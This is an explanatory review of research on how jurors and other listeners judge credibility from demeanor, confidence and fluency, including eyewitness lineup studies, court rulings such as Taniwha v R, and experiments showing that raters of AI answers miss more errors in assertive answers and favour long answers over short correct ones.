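All 64 juries discussed the content of the testimony, and 54 also discussed its delivery. Much of the discussion of content was sensible. In the rape trial, jurors compared the account of the complainer (the Scots law term for the alleged victim) with her injuries and noticed that the accused could not explain the bruises well. In the assault trial, one man who had been injured with a cleaver told the others that adrenaline can stop a person from feeling such a wound at first. This helped explain how the victim could have picked up the knife after the stabbing.

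But some jurors treated a good cue as a reason for doubt. Some thought the rape complainer remembered too much for someone who had experienced trauma. Others argued that she could have invented a story to fit her bruises. In 27 of the 32 rape juries, someone suggested that she wanted revenge because the accused would not resume their relationship, although the agreed evidence was only that they had spoken on the phone twice since it ended. No assault jury suggested that the victim had invented a story to fit his injuries. Prejudice could therefore still affect jurors a good deal if they were told to concentrate on content.

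The jurors made worse use of delivery. They distrusted witnesses who looked away, moved their hands or licked their lips, and some were very sure of these signs. One juror, who claimed to be familiar with body language, doubted the accused because he "looked to the left quite a bit." The rape complainer's tears persuaded some jurors, while others found her too calm or suspected that she was acting. Jurors made only three comments about emotion in all the assault deliberations. They apparently had a clear idea of how a rape victim should behave in court, but not of how a man who had been stabbed should.

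The counts record what jurors discussed but don't establish what decided their verdicts. Following standard Scottish directions, the judge had told jurors they could consider body language, so the study can't show how often they would have brought it up without that direction. Because every rape jury saw the same performance, the researchers could not test whether a calmer complainer would have fared worse. But two meta-analyses that Chalmers and colleagues cite found that people considered visibly distressed complainants more credible than controlled ones.

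### Veils and masks

*R. v. N.S.* rested partly on a factual assumption that psychologists could test. In *Less is more?*, Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil. In the first study, 232 Canadians judged witnesses in either veil more accurately than unveiled witnesses. A second study, with 291 people in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, partly replicated the result. According to Pacific Standard, these observers did better than chance only when the witnesses wore veils.

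Removing the distraction of the face does not explain why the hijab, which leaves the face visible, also helped observers detect lies. Leach and colleagues suspect that veils draw attention to the eyes, but earlier research found no general link between eye contact and lying. In another experiment, *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, 90 observers relied more on what witnesses said when the women wore niqabs, but the observers' accuracy did not change significantly. Together these studies do not support the claim that a niqab makes lies harder to detect, nor do they establish that veils reliably make lies easier to detect.

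The pandemic raised the same issue when courts required medical masks. In *Deception and lie detection in the courtroom*, Vrij and Hartwig (2021) found no research on exactly this question but concluded from the wider literature that masks were unlikely to harm jurors' ability to detect lies. Masks may still affect how honest a person looks. In *Face coverings increase apparent honesty and cooperativeness*, Lobmaier and Knoch (2023) showed 60 people portraits with and without masks. The masked faces generally looked more honest and cooperative, but the ratings were unrelated to how the people in the portraits had behaved in earlier studies. The raters saw only still pictures, so the experiment measured first impressions, while a juror who hears a witness for an hour has much more information.

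### What judges now tell juries

Several senior judges have accepted the main findings. Slaw's *Stop assessing credibility outside of the box* (2023) quotes the Ontario Court of Appeal on a "growing understanding of the fallibility" of judging credibility by demeanor. Legal Futures' *Leggatt* reports a lecture in which Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, compared judging truthfulness by demeanor to spinning a coin. Bar News (2023) discusses a 2021 Australian case in which a High Court judge warned of the "pernicious effect" of judging credibility by demeanor when a witness speaks through an interpreter.

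In *Taniwha v R* (2016), the Supreme Court of New Zealand had to decide how courts should respond to the research. A jury had convicted Lyonel Taniwha of raping his former partner. While giving evidence, she became distressed at a photograph of towels in his bathroom. She said he had forced one of them into her mouth. The prosecutor told jurors that her reaction was not faked and urged them to consider her demeanor, which he called "very compelling." On appeal, Taniwha's lawyer argued that judges should always tell jurors that demeanor cannot help them assess credibility.

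The court refused to make a warning compulsory and dismissed the appeal. It was concerned that jurors might take a warning late in the trial as a hint that the judge doubted a particular witness. In this case, that could have unfairly weakened evidence that had strong support elsewhere. The day after the alleged attack, the complainant had sent Taniwha a text mentioning the towel, and he had replied that he wouldn't do it again.

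The court encouraged judges to give jurors general advice at the start of any trial in which credibility is likely to be a major issue. Judges should suggest that jurors consider whether an account makes sense, has stayed consistent over time and fits the documents and other testimony. The court's model wording warns that watching witnesses "is not a good way to assess the truth or falsity" of what they say. A witness may hesitate while telling the truth or sound confident while lying or mistaken. The court also told judges to stop recommending body language as an aid and to be wary of appeals to "robust common sense."

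Scotland has had a similar argument. Chalmers and colleagues recommended that judges stop telling jurors to consider body language and instead explain why common beliefs about it are wrong. Cusine objected in *Mock trials no substitute for the real thing* that a direction to ignore body language should not be based on artificial trials. Chalmers and Leverick pointed out in their reply, *The truth about jurors and body language*, that they had not proposed such a direction and thought it might draw more attention to body language. By October 2026, the Judicial Institute's *Jury Manual* had a chapter on false assumptions about rape, other sexual offences and domestic abuse.

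English courts still allow evidence about how a complainant behaved outside the courtroom. In *BUV v R* (2025), the Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge to a father's testimony about changes in his daughter's demeanor after the alleged offenses. The defense had called this evidence speculative, according to the Public Defender Service. A father can compare his daughter's behavior with how she usually acts, which a juror cannot do with a stranger, but the change may still have more than one explanation.

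### Do warnings and other remedies work?

Telling people about demeanor can change how they discuss a witness. In an experiment by Ellison and Munro that Chalmers and colleagues describe, a judge or an expert told some mock jurors that rape victims react in many ways. These jurors talked less about the complainant's emotions than jurors who received no such guidance, and were more likely to suggest reasons why she might appear calm. In another experiment, by Coyle and Thomson, directions about the factors that go with truthful testimony helped mock jurors understand those factors better.

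In a 2022 experiment by Nitschke and colleagues, a judicial instruction about the effects of trauma led mock jurors to find complainants less credible regardless of how much emotion they showed. The participants worked online from written materials, and a real trial might go differently. Still, the result is a reason to take the New Zealand court's concern seriously, because the instruction seems to have made people more suspicious without making them more discerning. None of these three results shows that jurors became better at telling true testimony from false. It is similarly uncertain whether telling raters of AI answers to ignore tone or length would make their judgments more accurate.

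The Scottish mock trials suggest that a brief caution is easy to forget. The judge told jurors to make allowances for nerves, yet 27 juries used nervousness to assess witnesses, and jurors only occasionally reminded each other of the direction. The judge also said that a witness might lie about one thing and tell the truth about another, but most jurors who discussed the girlfriend's admitted lie in the assault trial still took it as a reason to doubt the rest of her evidence. Chalmers and colleagues recommend giving directions early, before jurors settle on a version of events, and explaining the reasons for them, because earlier research suggests that both steps make directions more effective.

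More ambitious remedies are harder to fit into a trial. Chalmers and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which trained observers averaged 75 percent accuracy when judging people questioned with special techniques, such as asking for events in reverse order. Courts could not easily adopt these methods within the rules of examination and cross-examination, and most jurors have no time for training. Blumenthal suggested putting witnesses behind a screen so that jurors could hear but not see them. A screen would hide fidgeting, but not hesitation or a tearful voice, and it would prevent a deaf juror from lip-reading.

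For judges, Denault recommends teaching legal psychology in law school and banning courses that promote unfounded claims about body language to legal professionals. Some Quebec judges have attended talks by advocates of "synergology," a discredited system for interpreting gestures.

The research also weakens one argument for appeals judges deferring to trial judges. If watching a witness adds little to a transcript, an appeals judge who reads the transcript is at little disadvantage in judging honesty. But the trial judge has usually spent longer with the whole case, and retrying every credibility dispute on appeal would make cases take much longer to resolve. *Cox v R* suggests that courts are not yet ready to give up deference, though appeals judges could defer less when a finding depends only on a witness's manner and documents contradict it.

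### Other reasons for live testimony

A transcript can hide what a witness meant. Timony cites the film *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a suspect repeats in disbelief "I shot the store clerk" and a sheriff takes it as a confession. In *Taniwha*, the New Zealand judges quoted an earlier ruling that "it's possible" can mean anything from "quite likely" to "pigs might fly," depending on the tone. The judges were concerned with what the witness was claiming, which jurors must understand before deciding whether it is true. An audio recording would resolve many of these ambiguities, so they are a better reason to hear witnesses than to see them.

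Denault and Patterson argue that lie detection is too narrow a test of what people lose when a trial moves online. Gestures can help listeners understand speech, and lawyers adjust their questions to witnesses' reactions. They add that removing the video would not make judges' and jurors' reasoning sound, since verbal and vocal cues can mislead them too. Video may give the face more influence by filling the screen with it, and other research has linked an untrustworthy-looking face to harsher sentences.

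Live questioning is valuable even if nobody in the room can tell from a witness's face whether they are lying. Unlike with a written statement, a lawyer can ask the witness about a gap in the story, confront them with a text message or make them commit to a detail that other evidence contradicts. Being in the same room also makes it harder for someone off camera to coach the witness or for the witness to consult hidden notes.

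Fairness to the accused is a separate reason to have witnesses testify in person. In *Coy v. Iowa*, the Supreme Court held that a screen between a defendant and his accusers violated his right to have them face him, even though the jury could see them. Two years later, *Maryland v. Craig* limited that right by allowing a child to testify by closed-circuit television where necessary to protect the child from trauma. The defendant's lawyer could still cross-examine the child, and the jury could still watch. The research on lie detection does not settle whether a person facing prison should be able to confront an accuser.

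## When is a confident or fluent speaker more likely to be right?

Confidence is a better guide to accuracy than fluency. A confident speaker is more likely to be right when the speaker is honest, was in a position to know, and has not yet had feedback or coaching. An eyewitness who is sure at a fair first lineup is usually correct. The same witness's certainty at trial may reveal very little about accuracy, and jurors can't tell by listening whether it is reliable.

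What confidence is worth depends on how often wrong speakers sound sure too:

odds after hearing a confident claim = odds before × (share of right claims that sound sure ÷ share of wrong claims that sound sure)

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being right, and speakers sound sure in 80 percent of their right claims and 40 percent of their wrong ones. Speakers are then twice as likely to sound sure when they are right, so hearing a confident claim raises the chance that it is right to two in three. If training makes speakers sound sure 95 percent of the time whether they are right or wrong, listeners can't use confidence to judge which claims are right.

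### Lies and honest mistakes

A liar's confidence mainly reflects acting ability. An honest but mistaken speaker believes the statement, and their confidence reflects how good their memory or knowledge seems to them. That impression can be wrong, but it has some connection to the facts. People's low accuracy at catching liars therefore doesn't show that confidence is useless for judging honest speakers.

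Relying on a speaker's confidence can mislead people when some speakers are lying. Tetterton and Warren (2005), in *Using Witness Confidence Can Impair the Ability to Detect Deception*, showed 41 students videotaped testimony from four people. Two told the truth and two lied, with one confident and one unconfident speaker in each pair. The students did no better than chance at telling true testimony from false. They rated confident testimony as more truthful and typically found the false stories more believable than the true ones.

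In a second experiment with 217 students, the researchers told some to use a speaker's confidence, told others not to, and gave the rest no instruction about it. Very few said they had relied on it, even among those told to. But there was only one speaker for each combination of confidence and honesty, and both liars were men and both truth-tellers were women, so something about a particular speaker or story could explain much of the result.

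### Why following confidence can be sensible

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that the person who sounds surest probably knows most. Thomas and McFadyen introduced it to describe two people who want the same outcome but have different information. If each speaks as confidently as their knowledge warrants, and the less confident one defers, they can reach the best decision without explaining all their evidence. The rule stops working when their interests diverge. For example, a buyer has little reason to trust a used-car dealer who confidently promises that an old car will last five more years.

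Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested this with pairs of students who earned money for good joint decisions. In the first experiment, 28 pairs tried to identify a culprit among nine photographs. One partner had a computer-made likeness that closely resembled one of the faces, and the other had one that resembled none of them well. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the culprit, 20 pence if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

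The better-informed partner's view prevailed in 61 percent of trials and the other partner's in 32 percent. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the poor likenesses chose the culprit 7 percent of the time. Participants with the same likenesses did so 60 percent of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Talking slightly reduced the better-informed partners' accuracy. They were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people who had worked alone with the good likenesses.

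Two further experiments used an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. In both, the better-informed partner prevailed in about 85 percent of trials. In the last experiment, half the pairs sat in separate rooms and typed messages. Pulford and colleagues expected these pairs to do worse because they couldn't see or hear each other, but they did about as well as the pairs who talked in person.

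Speed seems to have been one of the signals. Partners with strong evidence proposed an answer first in 73 percent of trials, and people who proposed first tended to get their way, even when their evidence was weak. Among people with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities prevailed more often.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of confidence, because Pulford and colleagues varied how much people knew and did not vary their confidence separately. Partners could also persuade each other with reasons, especially when describing faces. They had much less to discuss about the shapes, so confidence and speed probably mattered more for those.

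### What happens when listeners discover an error

People stop favoring a confident witness once they learn that the witness was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In their first experiment, which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain. In half the versions, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left the victim's room.

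Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. An uncertain witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. The experiment was small, with about 12 readers per version, but a second one with 103 people gave a similar result. They read two witnesses' conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first favored the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible.

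MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, had people choose between two witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They favored witnesses whose level of confidence was justified.

*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) tested whether good evidence protects a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong. Participants read accounts from two witnesses who disagreed about which car had caused an accident. Both witnesses named the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure. In the first experiment, 108 participants learned that both had named the wrong man, and then that the real passenger was his identical twin. In the second, 109 participants learned that both had named the right man, and then that neither could have seen his face. The table gives the percentage who believed the confident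 witness's account over the hesitant one's.

| What participants knew | Wrong, but with strong evidence | Right, but with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only how confident each witness was | 63% | 65% |
| Also whether the identification was right | 22% | 74% |
| Also how good the evidence for it was | 63% | 49% |

Strong evidence therefore restored trust in a confident witness who was wrong, and weak evidence reduced trust in one who was right. The recovery was only partial on a separate credibility scale from 1 to 6, where the confident witness's rating fell from 4.38 to 2.67 and then rose to 4.07. The hesitant witness lost no credibility after turning out to be right, despite having been underconfident.

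The researchers presented the twin and the camera footage as established facts. Listeners have less assurance when a speaker merely claims to have strong evidence. They can still sometimes recognize a poor reason. In experiments by Cash and Lane, summarized in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Contextual information influences lineup identification statements*, participants took a witness to be less confident when the witness justified an identification by a facial feature that others in the lineup shared, but not when the feature was unique to the chosen person. Listeners can recognize a poor reason this way only if they can compare it with the facts.

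Repeated feedback doesn't fully correct people's reliance on confidence either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and stated confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. They did this 54 times with each of seven advisers.

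Participants sensibly gave more weight to accurate advisers, but they also gave more weight to advisers who were more confident on average, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. They made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one answer to the next, which can be much more informative. An adviser who is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but gives no help in choosing which answers to trust. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate each adviser was, how confident it was on average, and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but this did not significantly improve participants' overall use of advice.

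### Experts who admit some doubt

Speakers can also lose credibility by sounding too sure, even when nobody has found an error. In one experiment, 299 American students watched an actor play an expert who testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In the least confident version, the expert's voice quivered and he stumbled over words. In the middle version, he spoke steadily and called himself "reasonably certain." In the most confident version, he spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain."

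The students found the middle version most credible and the least confident version least credible. They rated the middle expert as more likable and trustworthy than the most confident one, but not as significantly less confident. They may therefore have disliked the most confident expert's pushy manner more than the certainty. Tenney and colleagues compared only a sure witness with an unsure one, so their experiments could not have revealed a peak in credibility at medium confidence.

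Nobody could check the expert's prediction, so the result is about what persuades people rather than who is right. Students who found the expert more credible were more willing to recommend a death sentence.

### Eyewitnesses at the first lineup and at trial

The strongest evidence that confidence can indicate accuracy comes from police lineups. A proper photo lineup shows one suspect among at least five fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) sets out further conditions for a good test. The suspect must not stand out, and the police should tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The officer running the lineup should not know who the suspect is, and should record the witness's confidence immediately.

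Wixted and Wells reanalyzed experiments that aimed to meet these conditions. Typically, people watched a staged crime and then viewed a lineup, which included the culprit about half the time. Across 15 studies, witnesses who identified the suspect with 90 to 100 percent confidence were right 97.1 percent of the time. Those who were 0 to 20 percent confident were right 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random picks.

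The 97 percent figure depends partly on the fillers. For example, of 100 very confident witnesses, 85 might correctly identify the culprit and 15 might pick someone from a six-person lineup that doesn't include the culprit. If all six people are equally likely to be picked, an average of only 2.5 of the 15 wrong picks will fall on the innocent suspect. The other 12.5 will fall on fillers, and the police can ignore them because they know the fillers are innocent. That leaves 87.5 identifications of a suspect, of which 85, or 97 percent, are right, even though only 85 percent of the witnesses were right.

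Accuracy also depends on how often the lineup includes the culprit. If only a quarter of lineups did and witnesses behaved the same way, accuracy would fall to about 92 percent for the most confident identifications and 37 percent for the least confident.

Unfair lineups reduce accuracy more. In experiments where the suspect stood out, highly confident identifications were right only about 66 to 88 percent of the time. In one of these experiments, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye, and in the unfair lineups only the suspect had it. Confident witnesses were right about 66 percent of the time in the unfair lineups and about 86 percent in the fair ones. Even the fair lineups did worse than usual, which Wixted and Wells could not explain, so good procedure does not guarantee 97 percent accuracy.

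In a commentary that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argue that confidence may still help indicate accuracy when procedures are imperfect. In most of the unfair lineups, more confident witnesses were more accurate than less confident ones, but a juror would be badly mistaken to assume that a witness who was certain was nearly always right.

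Many courts came to distrust eyewitness confidence because older studies reported low correlations between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells obtained the original data for three of these studies, in which the correlation averaged .37. When they sorted the identifications by confidence, accuracy rose from 61 percent at the lowest level to 97 percent at the highest. The correlation across all witnesses can be modest even when the most certain witnesses are much more accurate than the least certain.

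In 2005, Georgia's Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty. The advice makes sense for certainty at trial, but it may lead jurors to overlook a witness's early doubts. Jennifer Thompson studied a photo lineup for almost five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her encouraging feedback, and by the trial in 1985 she was sure that he had raped her. The jury convicted him, and he spent more than 10 years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out.

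In experiments, telling honest witnesses "Good, you identified the suspect" after a mistaken identification raises their confidence by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The comment raises confidence less when the identification is correct, so accurate and mistaken witnesses become harder to tell apart. Witnesses also come to remember having been more certain from the start. Preparing for cross-examination can raise confidence too.

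The order of questions can change how confident a witness seems. In experiments by Michael and Garry, which the Psychonomic Society describes in *The dark side of easy questions*, people watched a staged crime and answered 30 questions. They got about 20 right whether the easy questions came first or last, but those who started with the easy ones were more confident in their memory overall. Other participants, acting as jurors, read the answers and confidence ratings. They thought the witnesses who started with easy questions had answered more questions correctly, and their estimates for the two orders differed by more than 10 percent.

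### Easy reading, repetition and accents

Processing fluency, or ease of understanding, can affect belief regardless of who is speaking. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. The color had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but people judged the easily readable statements true more often than chance. They did not do so for the less readable ones.

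Repetition has a similar influence, called the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time and others only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, true or false, but not for the others. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

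Believing a statement because it feels familiar may be reasonable in everyday life if people hear true statements more often than any particular false one. This habit fails when someone repeats a false statement, whether on purpose or by mistake. Speakers can also mislead themselves through repetition. Wixted and Wells suggest that witnesses who rehearse their testimony recall it more vividly and easily, which makes the memory seem truer even if it is false.

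A foreign accent may make a speaker less credible because it makes statements harder to understand. In 2010, Lev-Ari and Keysar reported that people rated trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" as less true when a non-native speaker read them aloud. The speakers were only reciting statements that someone else had supplied, so Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed the result to the effort of understanding the accent, not to prejudice about what foreigners know.

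Later experiments, including those by Souza and Markman in 2013 and by Stocker in Switzerland in 2017, did not find the effect, so it is doubtful that an accent lowers credibility just by being harder to understand. A juror may still distrust a witness with an accent because of prejudice, which these experiments with recited trivia were not designed to measure.

In William O'Barr's mock trials, jurors found witnesses more convincing, truthful and competent when they used a "powerful" style than when they used a "powerless" one, which contains more hedges and hesitations. O'Barr linked the powerless style to lower social status, so jurors who judge witnesses by style may be penalizing them for their background. Jurors also found experts less convincing when they used stilted, technical language than when they spoke formally but plainly.

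Hesitation before an answer can be more informative than a hesitant way of speaking. In Pulford and colleagues' study, the better-informed partner usually proposed an answer first. In Zonca and colleagues' study, participants answered faster when they were more confident, and they were also right more often then. The five minutes Thompson spent with the photographs were a useful warning of possible error. A prepared speech doesn't give listeners this clue because the speaker has already resolved or hidden any hesitation.

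### Conditions that make confidence informative

Confidence is a sign of accuracy only if it depends on what the speaker knows. It first matters whether the speaker could have known the answer, since a witness who never saw the passenger's face can be sincere and certain but right only by luck. It also helps to compare several answers from the same person, because some people sound sure about everything. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a verbal learning study in which confidence and accuracy had an average correlation of .48 within each person's answers. They doubted that such results would carry over to eyewitness testimony, where people may feel that they ought to know because they were there.

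Confidence also has to be free of coaching and feedback to be a good sign of accuracy, so the earliest record of it is usually the most useful. A juror who only watches a witness say "I'm certain" at trial cannot tell that the same witness said "I think" at the lineup.

The third condition is that speakers face consequences for being confidently wrong. *Speaker trustworthiness* describes confidence as a kind of commitment. Confident speakers are easier to believe but lose more of their reputation if they are wrong, so they have a reason to sound sure only when their evidence is good. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* makes a related distinction between a hiring committee, whose members all want the best applicant, and an influencer who projects confidence to sell a sponsored product.

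The penalty for being confidently wrong deters bluffing only if someone checks the claim and the speaker cares about the result. An expert who testifies regularly has more to lose than a bystander who testifies once. The penalty also does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a witness like Thompson, who believes her testimony, sees no reason to sound less sure.

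## Do raters of AI answers reward confidence and polish over accuracy?

Raters often do, especially when they don't check the facts. In the main experiments, raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers, and crowd workers preferred long answers with serious mistakes to short correct ones. Raters still gave accuracy some credit. Their preference for confidence is also limited, because they tend to penalize hedges without rewarding expressions of certainty. The best-known results involve 2023 models, whose error rates are out of date, but people reading the answers behaved similarly in experiments from 2026.

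### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues first estimated how much each kind of error lowered a text's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had a much smaller effect. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, each appearing in less than 1 percent of texts.

Raters may not mind factual errors much, or they may not notice them. A second experiment suggests that not noticing them is a large part of the problem. The researchers gave five AI models instructions that changed how their answers sounded. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively," and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more were to use simple language or complex language. Raters saw the prompt and the answers but not these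 instructions. Separate groups scored the answers' overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

Telling a model to sound confident might also cause it to make more errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

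| Hidden instruction | Marked by raters | Found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the raters marked fewer. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught only about 57 percent of the errors in the uncertain answers, 21 percent in the ordinary ones and 9 percent in the authoritative ones. Raters also overlooked most misstatements of the prompt in the authoritative answers, marking them in 2.6 percent of those answers when the researchers found them in 19.3 percent.

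Complex language had less influence. Raters marked factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

The estimates of the true error rates are imprecise because the 300 checked answers included only about 60 for each instruction. For the authoritative answers, 24.6 percent is about 14 answers. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own marks were not strictly unbiased. Still, neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent.

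A harder problem is that the instructions changed what the answers claimed as well as how they sounded. The uncertain answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so raters had less to check. The instruction to sound uncertain also raised refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, so with refusals left out, the uncertain answers cover a somewhat different set of prompts. The experiment shows that raters miss more errors in answers written to sound authoritative, but not how much of the difference comes from tone alone.

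Raters also had little incentive to check facts. Their instructions were to look them up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers whether they did or not. Median pay across the study was more than £13 an hour. To earn that much, a rater would have less than three minutes per pair to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven kinds of error. Someone who verified each claim would have earned much less an hour.

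Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Different people scored assertiveness and quality, so the correlation doesn't come from individual raters being generous about everything. But the assertiveness raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and an answer may be persuasive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine whether assertiveness leads to quality or the reverse. They also found that some models' answers earned similar quality scores with less assertiveness, so an answer doesn't have to sound forceful to please raters.

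### How a bad impression spreads

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with answers written for a different prompt. This also tested whether raters could judge one quality at a time. They told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and a recipe contains the same number of factual errors whether it appears below a question about cooking or one about car repair.

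Raters correctly marked the mismatched answers as less relevant. They also marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, although the mismatch could not have caused either. They did not mark them as more repetitive or worse formatted, so the bad impression affected only some of their other judgments.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer that influences their later judgments, which psychologists call a halo effect. The effect seems strongest for errors that take effort to check.

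Some raters may have misunderstood the question. If the prompt contains a news article and the answer summarizes a different one, a rater could reasonably think that the summary gets the facts wrong, despite the instructions. The test also shows only that a bad impression can affect other ratings. The results for authoritative answers suggest that a good impression can also hide errors, but the mismatched answers don't test this directly.

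### Long wrong answers and short right ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers so that they would know where the errors were. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited by hand any that didn't follow instructions. Some versions were correct, while others contained factual, spelling or grammatical errors. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50.

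A total of 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs and could call a tie. They covered all 5,280 combinations, including both orders of every pair. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the pairs. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1000.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
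| Long, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Long, grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, and experts did the opposite. Under the Elo formula, with a tie counted as half a win, the long answer would beat the short one about 58 percent of the time among crowd workers and about 31 percent of the time among experts.

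Experts also preferred longer answers. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points among crowd workers and 133 among experts. But several major errors lowered a long answer's score by only 66 points among crowd workers, compared with 270 among experts. Crowd workers therefore penalized brevity almost twice as much as serious errors.

Spotting these mistakes did not take specialist knowledge. One answer recommended dealing with stress by drinking 10 cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga," a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had also removed questions about mathematics, coding and other topics that often take extra effort to check. Inattention is a more likely explanation than ignorance. Workers could submit a rating after 20 seconds, but most people would need longer than that to read two 100-word answers.

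The crowd workers' ratings for all 12 versions fell between 921 and 1091. We would expect ratings this close together if many workers chose almost at random or called a tie, so the results show a weak preference for length and a weaker one for accuracy. Preferring a longer answer isn't always a mistake, because it may contain more useful information, but the preference is harder to defend when the extra information is bad advice.

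The expert results are less precise than the table suggests. With 200 comparisons shared among 12 versions, each version appeared only about 33 times, so chance could move its rating by dozens of points. The experts qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which shows good English but not necessarily knowledge of the topic. Experts and crowd workers who judged the same pairs agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

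AI judges of the time showed a similar bias. GPT-4's ratings gave long answers with several minor factual errors a higher Elo score than short correct ones (1206 to 1096), and Claude 1 also favored the long answers. GPT-4 sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors even after identifying them. Wu and Aji also tried separate scales for accuracy, helpfulness and language, which improved GPT-4's ratings but not the crowd workers'.

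In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied errors that a model had made on its own and used raters who knew the field. They took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52 percent of these answers, then had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones.

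The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39 percent of the time. When they preferred a wrong answer, they said it was comprehensive and well written. Polish misled them in a substantial minority of cases, but overall they favored the human answers and rated them higher for correctness. Both percentages are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants.

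### Hedges, plain statements and certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for certainty in four public datasets of comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. They searched the preferred and rejected texts for hedges and expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure."

Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent compared with 2.72 percent, although they should have been less common there if raters simply liked confidence. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9 percent more often than text expressing certainty. They chose hedged text 9 percent less often than plain text and 8 percent less often than text expressing certainty.

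Raters seem to like plain statements best and hedged ones least. Zhou and colleagues call this a bias against uncertainty, but the comparisons can't show that this preference is a mistake. A person or model may hedge because they know less, and then the hedged answer may well be worse. The differences in the rates are also small, and one of the four collections has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the preferences may not be human.

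Evidence from newer models supports this caution. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would have had some reason to mark down a hedged answer. But 75.3 percent of the wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 88.9 percent of the right ones. The model is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to leave out a hedge when it is right as when it is wrong. If an answer starts with a 50 percent chance of being right, the lack of a hedge raises that chance to about 54 percent.

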